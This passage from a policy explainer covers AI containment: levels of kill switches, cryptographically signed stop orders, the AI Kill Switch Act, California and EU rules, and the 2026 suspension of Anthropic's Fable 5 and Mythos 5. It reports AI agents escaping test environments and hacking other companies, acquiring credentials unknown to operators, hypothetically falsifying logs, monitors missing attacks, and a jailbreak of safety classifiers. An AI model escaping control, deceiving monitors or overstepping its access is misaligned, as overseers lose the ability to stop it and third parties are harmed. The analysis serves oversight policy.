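# Containing advanced AI: kill switches, encryption-based control and decentralisation

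## What it takes to stop an AI system

Containing an AI system means limiting what it can reach or do, and includes keeping the ability to stop it. A kill switch, or off-switch, is any mechanism for quickly halting or restricting a running AI system. Both terms entered ordinary politics in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their intended controls and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and code. On July 23, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

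*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses "containment" more narrowly, to mean only the steps that stop an incident already under way, and treats removing the threat afterwards as a separate task. The wider sense is more useful for comparing measures, since several have to be in place long before any incident.

### Where an AI system is

The core of an AI system is a model, which is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Once training has set these numbers, they are a file like any other. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

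The file containing a model's weights does nothing until someone runs it. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. It happens in data centres on AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for this kind of arithmetic (most of them are graphics processors, or GPUs). When a person types a question to a chatbot, the text travels over the network to a data centre, the accelerators combine it with the weights, and the answer travels back. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once, often in several buildings. Switching off the accelerators stops inference but doesn't delete the file, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can start the model again.

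According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of a few GPUs is enough to run it afterwards. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that a dangerous system could run in many more places than could have trained it, and that those places are smaller and harder to spot. A government that can find every training site may still miss most of the places where the finished model could run.

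Who can stop a model depends on who holds its weights. Users reach a hosted model over a network, while its developer or a cloud company keeps the weights and can turn it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot turn off the copies others have made. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability in question. Discussions of kill switches tend to skip an intermediate arrangement, in which a developer licenses closed weights to another firm that adapts them and runs them on rented machines. Colgan and colleagues point out that the developer's contract may then govern what the customer builds and sells without giving the developer any operational control.

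A model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. An AI agent acts more directly, planning and carrying out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. It may create files, take actions on websites or delegate work to other agents. Its access to the tools and accounts it uses depends on credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program use a service. The model runs in one data centre, but its actions take effect wherever its credentials are valid. Revoking those credentials can stop the actions without interfering with the model, provided that someone has a complete list of them. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts unknown to their operators.

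### Switches at several levels

Engineers have built emergency shutdown systems for decades. Refineries and chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when hazardous conditions appear. Nuclear reactors have the SCRAM, a rapid shutdown, and stock exchanges have automatic trading halts. Gruetzemacher classes the last two as circuit-breakers, meaning interventions that people set up in advance, that trip without waiting for a decision, and that allow a quick reset. In all these cases the designers knew where the process was and had decided beforehand what would count as a safe stop. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes the factory version as one big switch for all the machines. Nitzberg says that for AI the idea is still more "an aspiration than a reality".

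Stopping an AI system is difficult partly because there are too many possible switches, controlled by too many parties. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the options by intervention level, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software through which a system acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the parties with technical control over the switch. The owner need not be the company that developed the AI. Colgan and colleagues, working separately on American emergency powers, also name the party able to take each step. Combining the two accounts gives roughly the following picture.

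| Level | Example of an action | Who can take it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one accelerator or a group of them | Data-centre operator | Other jobs on the same chips |
| Facility | Shut down a whole data centre, or cut its electricity | Data-centre operator; from outside, the utility or grid operator | The work of every customer in the building |
| Network | Block a single address, or disconnect many | Cloud company, internet carriers and exchanges | Little for one address; unrelated traffic for a wide block |
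| Model access | Restrict or close the interface through which software calls the model | Developer or hosting company | Products that depend on that model, if the closure is general |
| Account | Revoke an agent's credentials or suspend a customer | Developer, cloud company or the service that issued the credentials | That customer's other work |

Every level offers both a narrow and a broad way to stop an AI system. Products that offer this range already exist at the account level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The model keeps running for everyone else.

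The right switch depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who misuses a commercial model through its ordinary interface with an agent that has escaped from a closed test environment without its operator's knowledge. The criminal leaves a trail to an account and a network address, and the host can block either. Stopping the agent may require several broader switches together, held by companies that have to coordinate. This causes more side effects and takes longer, even though speed matters more in this case.

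There are also degrees of stopping. Bengio and colleagues define an agent as interruptible if human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, using mechanisms it cannot tamper with. They recommend slowing or pausing the agent first, then isolating it, and finally terminating it fully. An operator who can pause an agent with little disruption will probably do so on weaker evidence than one whose only option is to close a data centre.

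### Six conditions for a shutdown

A switch is one part of shutting down an AI system. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. They list what the ability to intervene depends on: observing the behaviour, locating its source, having effective authority, isolating the parts, and having independent alternatives for any important function that relies on the system. They acknowledge that they offer no way to score these factors. Feldgoise and colleagues add the need to verify the result. Together, these make six conditions for a shutdown by any mechanism.

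**Someone has to notice the problem.** After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios reports that Anthropic, in tests of its monitoring for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, ran 40 simulated attacks past the monitor ten times each. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 every time. A kill switch that depends on an alarm fails when the alarm fails. Some safeguards, such as a permanent limit on what an agent may do, work whether or not anyone has spotted a danger.

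To stop an AI system, someone must locate it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) state in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that authorities must know where AI hardware is in order to inspect it or shut it down. Once the location is known, the physical shutdown may be trivial. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall, speaking of a local cutoff. He called the same task on a global scale almost impossible. Locating an agent also requires knowing which accounts it is using, which an inventory of chips will not show.

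**Stopping an AI system requires someone who has the authority to do so and can prove it.** Legal power and technical control often belong to different people. An official with the right to order a stop may be unable to carry it out, while the data-centre technician who could do so may lack the authority. The recipient of the order must also be able to check that it comes from someone with authority, because otherwise anyone who finds the off-switch can use it to cause harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges.

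**The order must reach every copy.** Stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or someone can stop them too. Copies are common because, as Barnett explains, ordinary training already spreads a model's weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Colgan and colleagues warn that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Speed also matters because once other people or programs have acted on a system's outputs, a shutdown can prevent further damage but not undo the earlier damage.

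**Someone checks the result.** This means confirming both that a particular group of machines has stopped and that no copy survives elsewhere. The first is fairly easy as long as the instruments are independent of the system (Colgan and colleagues consider an agent that feeds its operators falsified logs). The second is harder, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. A developer could delete every copy in good faith and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. Gruetzemacher's separate step of removing the threat belongs here too, because operators who reconnect everything while a dormant copy remains face the same threat again.

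**Essential work must be able to continue without the system.** An organisation is dependent on an AI system when stopping it would cause serious harm or cost. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that such an organisation may have both the legal authority and the physical access to stop the system, yet be unwilling to do so because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the job and rehearsed transitions make stopping less disruptive. A second copy of the same AI is a poor fallback because it preserves the hazard along with the service. Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage.

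Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. A broad switch requires less knowledge of where the system is, since someone who knows only which building it is in can still cut off the whole building. But a broader switch also interrupts more unrelated work, which makes it harder to find someone willing to authorise it. Good detection and good records of hardware and credentials are valuable largely because they make narrow switches sufficient.

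### Keys, signatures and the dead-man's switch

In many designs, an order to stop or permission to continue is sent as a message over a network. The receiving machine must be able to tell a real message from a forged one, and a display name is not enough. The standard tool is a pair of keys, which are two very large, mathematically related numbers generated by software. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. Working out the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computation.

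To sign a message, the owner's software combines the message with the private key to produce a short string of characters called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the message and the key. The test fails if even one letter of the message has been changed, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes. An emergency authority could therefore publish its public key once, and every data centre could check for itself that an order came from the holder of the private key. The message should also carry a date or serial number, because otherwise an eavesdropper could record a genuine order and resend it later.

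Signing a message leaves it readable. Hiding its content requires encryption, one form of which, homomorphic encryption, allows computation on data without decrypting it. A signature shows that someone used the right private key, but the key could have been stolen, and a validly signed order may still be unwise. A signature also does not compel the agent to obey. *The Law of Stop* concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce the authority to stop an agent, and that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. The program or circuit that checks the signature must therefore be outside the agent's reach.

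An ordinary kill switch does nothing until an order arrives, so a cut cable or blocked connection leaves the system running. A dead-man's switch instead stops the system unless permission to continue keeps arriving. The name refers to the pedal or handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the train from braking. In the version for AI that Nitzberg described to Hall, a signal is built into each data-center chip, and the system does not operate unless a message comes from the authorities every minute. Proposals for chip licences build on the same idea, with a signed message that permits a limited amount of computation.

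A dead-man's switch stops an AI system when messages renewing its permission to run stop arriving. A network fault, a lost key or a dispute inside the licensing authority can therefore stop legitimate work too. A shorter interval between messages stops a dangerous system sooner but makes these accidental shutdowns more likely. With a one-minute interval, a runaway system loses its permission almost at once, but so does a hospital's system during a two-minute network outage. With a one-month interval, outages hardly matter, but a dangerous system may keep running for weeks. Whatever the interval, the switch cannot stop copies of the weights on hardware that lacks it.

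## The AI Kill Switch Act and similar laws

U.S. federal law does not require developers of powerful AI models to be able to turn them off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest companies to have this ability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917.

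At the end of November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

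### Which companies, and what they must be able to do

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or something that incorporates it, and offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. A lawyer interviewed for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects few companies to reach the threshold.

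The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so it may miss new models. A model released in January 2027, for example, would have earned nothing in 2026. The wording allows the test to apply either to each model separately or to a whole product line. Under the first reading, a company's newest and most capable system would escape the law until the following year, while under the second it would be covered from its first day. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could settle the question then.

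A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end user access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Presumably a shutdown also covers the surrounding software, such as the tools and scheduled jobs an agent acts through. None of this requires new technology for a hosted model. The duty adds a requirement to build the controls before an emergency and keep them working.

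The Act also lists milder measures. A company could slow inference, limit users' access or the computing available to the system, disable a single capability, or suspend the system. It could also move an operation that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk, before any incident. Lieu's office, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes the Act as establishing this graduated framework. That slightly overstates what the Act does. The Secretary must *consider* requiring the framework, along with the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but could lawfully issue a rule containing only the four basic abilities. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rule is due 90 days after enactment, while the government's voluntary standards for how to carry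 out a shutdown are due after 180.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
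- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

These thresholds are very uneven. Unintended conduct counts only once it has caused a disaster, but the other three kinds require no harm. If an agent hides one trivial action from a monitor, that is a covered incident, which the company must report to the government and which allows the Secretary to issue an order. Any action the Secretary orders must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so hiding a trivial action would not justify closing a whole service.

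In another respect, the power is narrower than some supporters suggest. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". A credible risk can trigger the company's own graduated measures, if the Secretary has required them, but it cannot support an emergency order. The list of grounds for an order does not include test results showing that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or the discovery of a way around a model's safeguards. Such a discovery led the Commerce Department to restrict two Anthropic models in June, although Lieu's office names that episode among the problems the bill addresses. The low thresholds partly make up for this, because the Secretary could act on concealment and tampering with monitors, which will often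 come before serious damage.

### One order through time

If a company discovers that an agent on its live service has disabled a monitor, it has 15 days to report this to the Department of Homeland Security. That deadline is slow for software. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days in July. An episode of that length could end more than a week before the report was due.

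The Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that defends civilian networks. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. This stage has no deadline.

Once the order is issued, the company must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the operating records), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. The Secretary must also send Congress a report explaining the decision.

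The company can petition the Secretary to reconsider until noon on March 22, but the system stays off in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a petition still unanswered after March 27 counts as refused. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files by May 19, the sixtieth day. The bill rules out a stay only for the petition to the Secretary, so the court could probably suspend the order while it considered the case.

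The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for a restart. Unless a court intervenes, a system could stay off for as long as the Secretary chooses. A two-month shutdown might do lasting damage to a company with one main product, even if the court later found the order unlawful.

Because this law requires the weights to be preserved, a shutdown is reversible. Investigators can study the model that misbehaved, and the company can restart it if the order turns out to be a mistake. The risk is that someone could steal the weights of a dangerous model or run it again. But a duty to destroy the weights would also destroy evidence, and the government still could not be certain they were gone, because nobody can yet verify deletion.

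### The fine

Ordinary violations carry a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order carries one of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary can impose either penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the penalty builds up during an emergency but the government collects it later.

*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November. That is roughly $137 million a day, so the maximum fine equals about three and a half hours of revenue. If the government ordered OpenAI to stop a model that brought in more than 15 percent of its revenue, obeying would cost more in lost sales than the fine for refusing. This somewhat overstates the incentive to refuse, since stopping the model would also reduce computing bills. A company that only just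 meets the $500 million threshold has daily revenue of about $1.4 million, and the same fine is nearly fifteen times that. The fine equals daily revenue for a company with annual revenue of $7.3 billion. The penalty is therefore ruinous for the smallest covered company but bearable for the companies with the most capable models.

A large developer would still have other reasons to obey. The Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for its own order, and a company that defies a court faces much worse than a fixed daily penalty. But going to court takes time. Under a grace provision, a violation caused by a "technical defect" also doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose off-switch failed when the government ordered the company to use it.

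None of these provisions lets officials stop the machines directly. CISA may inspect a site to check that the company has complied, but the company's staff stop the machines. DW also notes that the Act, even if it passes, will rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Colgan and colleagues find this typical of current proposals, which settle who should decide to stop a system but give much less attention to how anyone would carry out that decision.

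### Would it have covered the July incident?

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the escape of OpenAI's models and the break-in at Hugging Face. As worded, the bill would probably not have applied to those events.

The main obstacle is that all four kinds of covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation" of its models' cyber capabilities. Roll Call also reports that the agent combined a GPT model with another that OpenAI had not yet released. An unreleased model has no outside users or revenue, so on its own it would fail two of the requirements for coverage.

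The Secretary could argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent inside another company's servers is no longer in one. But the phrase "other structured testing" weakens this argument. The bill does not define it, and it seems to describe an internal evaluation quite well, so OpenAI would have had a respectable case in court.

The mismatch may be due to timing. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The drafters apparently had in mind products already released to customers, and the exclusion makes sense for those. Testers provoke models into deception and sabotage every day, and a law that required companies to report each success would punish those that test most. But Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)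 acknowledges that, after the OpenAI breach, Anthropic and Meta also had models that hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. The exclusion therefore seems to put much of the summer's evidence for the bill outside its scope. An exclusion limited to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment would protect testers equally well.

Even with that change, an order might not have helped much in July, because OpenAI could already stop its own models at any time and only needed to be alerted sooner.

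### Open weights and models in internal use

Lieu told CNBC on August 6 that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He said people can change whatever they want once they have downloaded the weights, so "you can't really work with the companies to fix their models". He left open the possibility of adding such models to an alert system later.

His reading fits the definitions for a company that only publishes weights, since it does not offer a hosted service and may earn nothing directly from the model. But a company that rents out access to an open-weight model could meet every requirement, including the revenue threshold, whether or not it developed the model. The government could then order that company to stop its own service, but everyone else's copies would keep running. The Secretary must take into account how developers release their weights when updating the definitions,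 so later rules could extend the law's coverage, but they would not give developers control over copies that others run.

TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* concludes that a legal kill switch without the technical infrastructure behind it "is a declaration rather than a control". This is right about models whose weights have been released, but too harsh about hosted models, for which the infrastructure largely exists.

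The bill also does not cover powerful systems that a company uses only internally. A developer could have an unreleased model write its code and run its research, with wide access to its internal network, and have no obligations to the government under the bill until it offered the model to outsiders. This gap may become more serious than the omission of open weights, because companies keep the most capable models in-house for the first months after building them.

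### Who decides, what stops and when

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear "who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off, and when it's justified". The AI Kill Switch Act answers all three questions, though not always well.

The bill gives the decision to one member of the President's cabinet, who also rules on the first appeal. An administration could use this power against a company it dislikes. The worry has some basis, since TechRound reports that the Pentagon tried in 2026 to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement statute and that a federal judge found the attempt was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Supporters can reply that the Act requires a listed incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to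 a court. Those are real limits, but every outside check except the consultation comes after the system has been shut down. An order that expired after a week or two unless a judge renewed it would take effect just as fast and be much harder to abuse.

The bill is less clear about what an order would shut off. An "artificial intelligence system" under the bill may be a model or any software, hardware or tool that operates autonomously by using one. An order against a model could halt thousands of products built on it, while an order against one product would leave the model running in the others. Wintermeier argues in *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think* that the metaphor hides how models work and how they get out of control. This objection applies more to the bill's name than to its provisions, which permit the suspension of a single account and invite the Secretary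 to require gentler measures.

The Act lists the specific incidents that allow the Secretary to order a shutdown, but it gives little guidance on the response beyond the word "proportionate". It does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm of stopping a system against the harm of letting it run when deciding whether to issue an order. It mentions the risk to critical infrastructure only as something to consider when writing the general rules. A hospital or power company that relies on the model would get notice "to the extent practicable", and perhaps a backup if the rules had required one.

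The best argument for the bill is that a statute with a named official, listed incidents and a route to court would improve on the government's existing powers. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the view of the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who wrote after the June export-control order that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. However, the Act would add a new power without repealing any old one, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to export controls.

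Supporters also deny that the law would slow the industry. Lieu compares it to crash testing for cars and says it leaves companies free to build their models as they wish. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in high-stakes markets that their competitors can't enter. That is plausible for a bank choosing a supplier, but if customers already pay for reliable off-switches, it is less clear why the law must require them. A stronger argument for a legal requirement is that a runaway agent mostly harms people who never bought it, as happened to Hugging Face. Lieu's office also cites a poll by The AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters backed a guaranteed shutdown capability, though this doesn't show whom those voters would trust to use it.

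Other critics argue that the switch itself would be dangerous. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen make this case in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* warns that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s government plan for encryption hardware that officials could unlock with spare keys. Security experts objected that anyone who obtained the keys could use them too.

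The comparison only partly fits. Under the Act, an official sends an order and the company's own staff carry it out, using controls that a hosting company needs anyway for maintenance and security. The government does not get a key or a remote connection to anyone's servers. Still, a control that can stop a model used by millions of people is an attractive target for an intruder or a disgruntled employee. The bill contains no requirement to secure it and no procedure for a company to check that an emergency order really comes from the Secretary, though a requirement for signed orders would be easy to add.

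### California

California tried to legislate first. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). The bill would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. This meant halting the training, the model and any modified versions, as far as the developer controlled them. The clause was better drafted than the federal one in two ways. It applied to models that no customer had yet used, and its wording about control made clear that a developer cannot switch off copies held by others.

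Newsom's main reason for the veto was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also relies on a $100 million threshold for computing costs.

Two years later Newsom changed course. His executive order of September 18, 2026 told state agencies to recommend by November 16 how the law could require a kill switch, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. It also sought recommendations on how to extend incident reporting, the area where the federal bill is weakest, to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the summer's hackings. Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026)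 named four advisers and mentioned a proposal to place independent verifiers inside the leading companies.

The recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and independent testing would cover every stage from training to deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, and that the deadline for reporting a critical incident would shrink from 15 days to 48 hours. Reserving the state's power as a fallback seems sensible, because the company can nearly always act faster than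 an official. The shorter deadline is much better suited to how quickly these incidents develop.

In early December these were still recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". The state's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over the attacks its agents carried out. Although a lawsuit cannot stop a running system, it can make carelessness expensive without a new statute.

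### Britain, the European Union and the rest of Congress

A British amendment of May 2026 targeted data centres. The government has rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline argument is that Britain would remain exposed to systems built in the United States whatever it did at home. That is true of any national measure, but a kill switch could still be useful because a dangerous agent might one day be running in a British building.

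The European Union already has a different kind of power in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Because the fine grows with turnover, it avoids the main defect of the American one. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of the maximum American penalty.

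A provider barred from the European market can keep running the same weights for customers elsewhere, and an escaped agent can attack a European company even if the provider has no European customers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December, over agents that left their test environments. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. If they are right, the European and American texts have nearly the same gap.

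Congress has other kill-switch proposals before it. Feldgoise and colleagues link to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and to a House bill from Tom Kean Jr., a Republican from New Jersey. Kean introduced his bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on September 24. According to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, it would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, could matter more to California than any of these bills. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown orders, but a state that could not demand prompt incident reports would often learn too late that it had reason to order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline on November 19 under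 which more protective state laws would survive. No matching bill text had appeared by the end of November. Lieu has said he would reject any federal law that stops states from going further.

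## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most capable models. The department acted under export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic responded that evening by cutting off all customers worldwide from both models, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

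Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The company released both on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and repair flaws in software. Only Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. A technique for bypassing such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

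### The hours before the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models, found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

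Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. Another person close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. Anthropic evidently knew about the jailbreak before Friday, but it may not have known that anyone in government considered it an emergency.

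The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the main clause, which required a licence for any export "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied immediately and until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the laws he was relying on but didn't explain why these two models needed controls, so Anthropic had to infer the reason from officials' spoken comments.

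Anthropic's suspension notice, as copied in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timestamped 8:50 p.m. Eastern, three and a half hours after the letter. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, posted a notice about half an hour later, judging by the timestamp in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

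### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. The order therefore covered a customer in Paris, a Canadian engineer working in California on a temporary visa, and many of Anthropic's own staff.

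Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A network address or credit card gives some idea of where a customer is, but is weak evidence of citizenship. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that selective compliance would have required citizenship details for every customer's employees and subscribers, and the same checks by every company that hosts or resells the model. Many requests also come from software rather than a person typing, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that internal tools and automated agents can pass a foreign employee's request to the model indirectly. Because the deadline was immediate and mistakes carried criminal penalties, cutting off everyone was the only safe way to comply.

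Officials had telephoned that afternoon to demand a worldwide shutdown. Lutnick's letter did not order one, but it led to one. Anthropic could block an account but had no way to sort users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone.

The speed of the suspension is good evidence that hosted models can be withdrawn quickly when their developer cooperates. Every copy that customers could reach ran on servers belonging to Anthropic or to cloud companies that acted at its request, so Anthropic's decision was enough. Anthropic had resisted the telephone demand, then obeyed the letter within hours while publicly disagreeing with it. If it had refused, Lutnick could have sought penalties later, but he couldn't have turned the models off himself. The episode doesn't show how to stop a system that acts on its own, because these models were running normally and did nothing to stay available.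 The letter also couldn't have disabled copies of the weights held by anyone else.

The order ended access to the models but did not necessarily end inference at Anthropic. It did not prohibit American staff from using the models, and Anthropic presumably kept running Fable 5 while it developed and tested a fix.

### What customers lost

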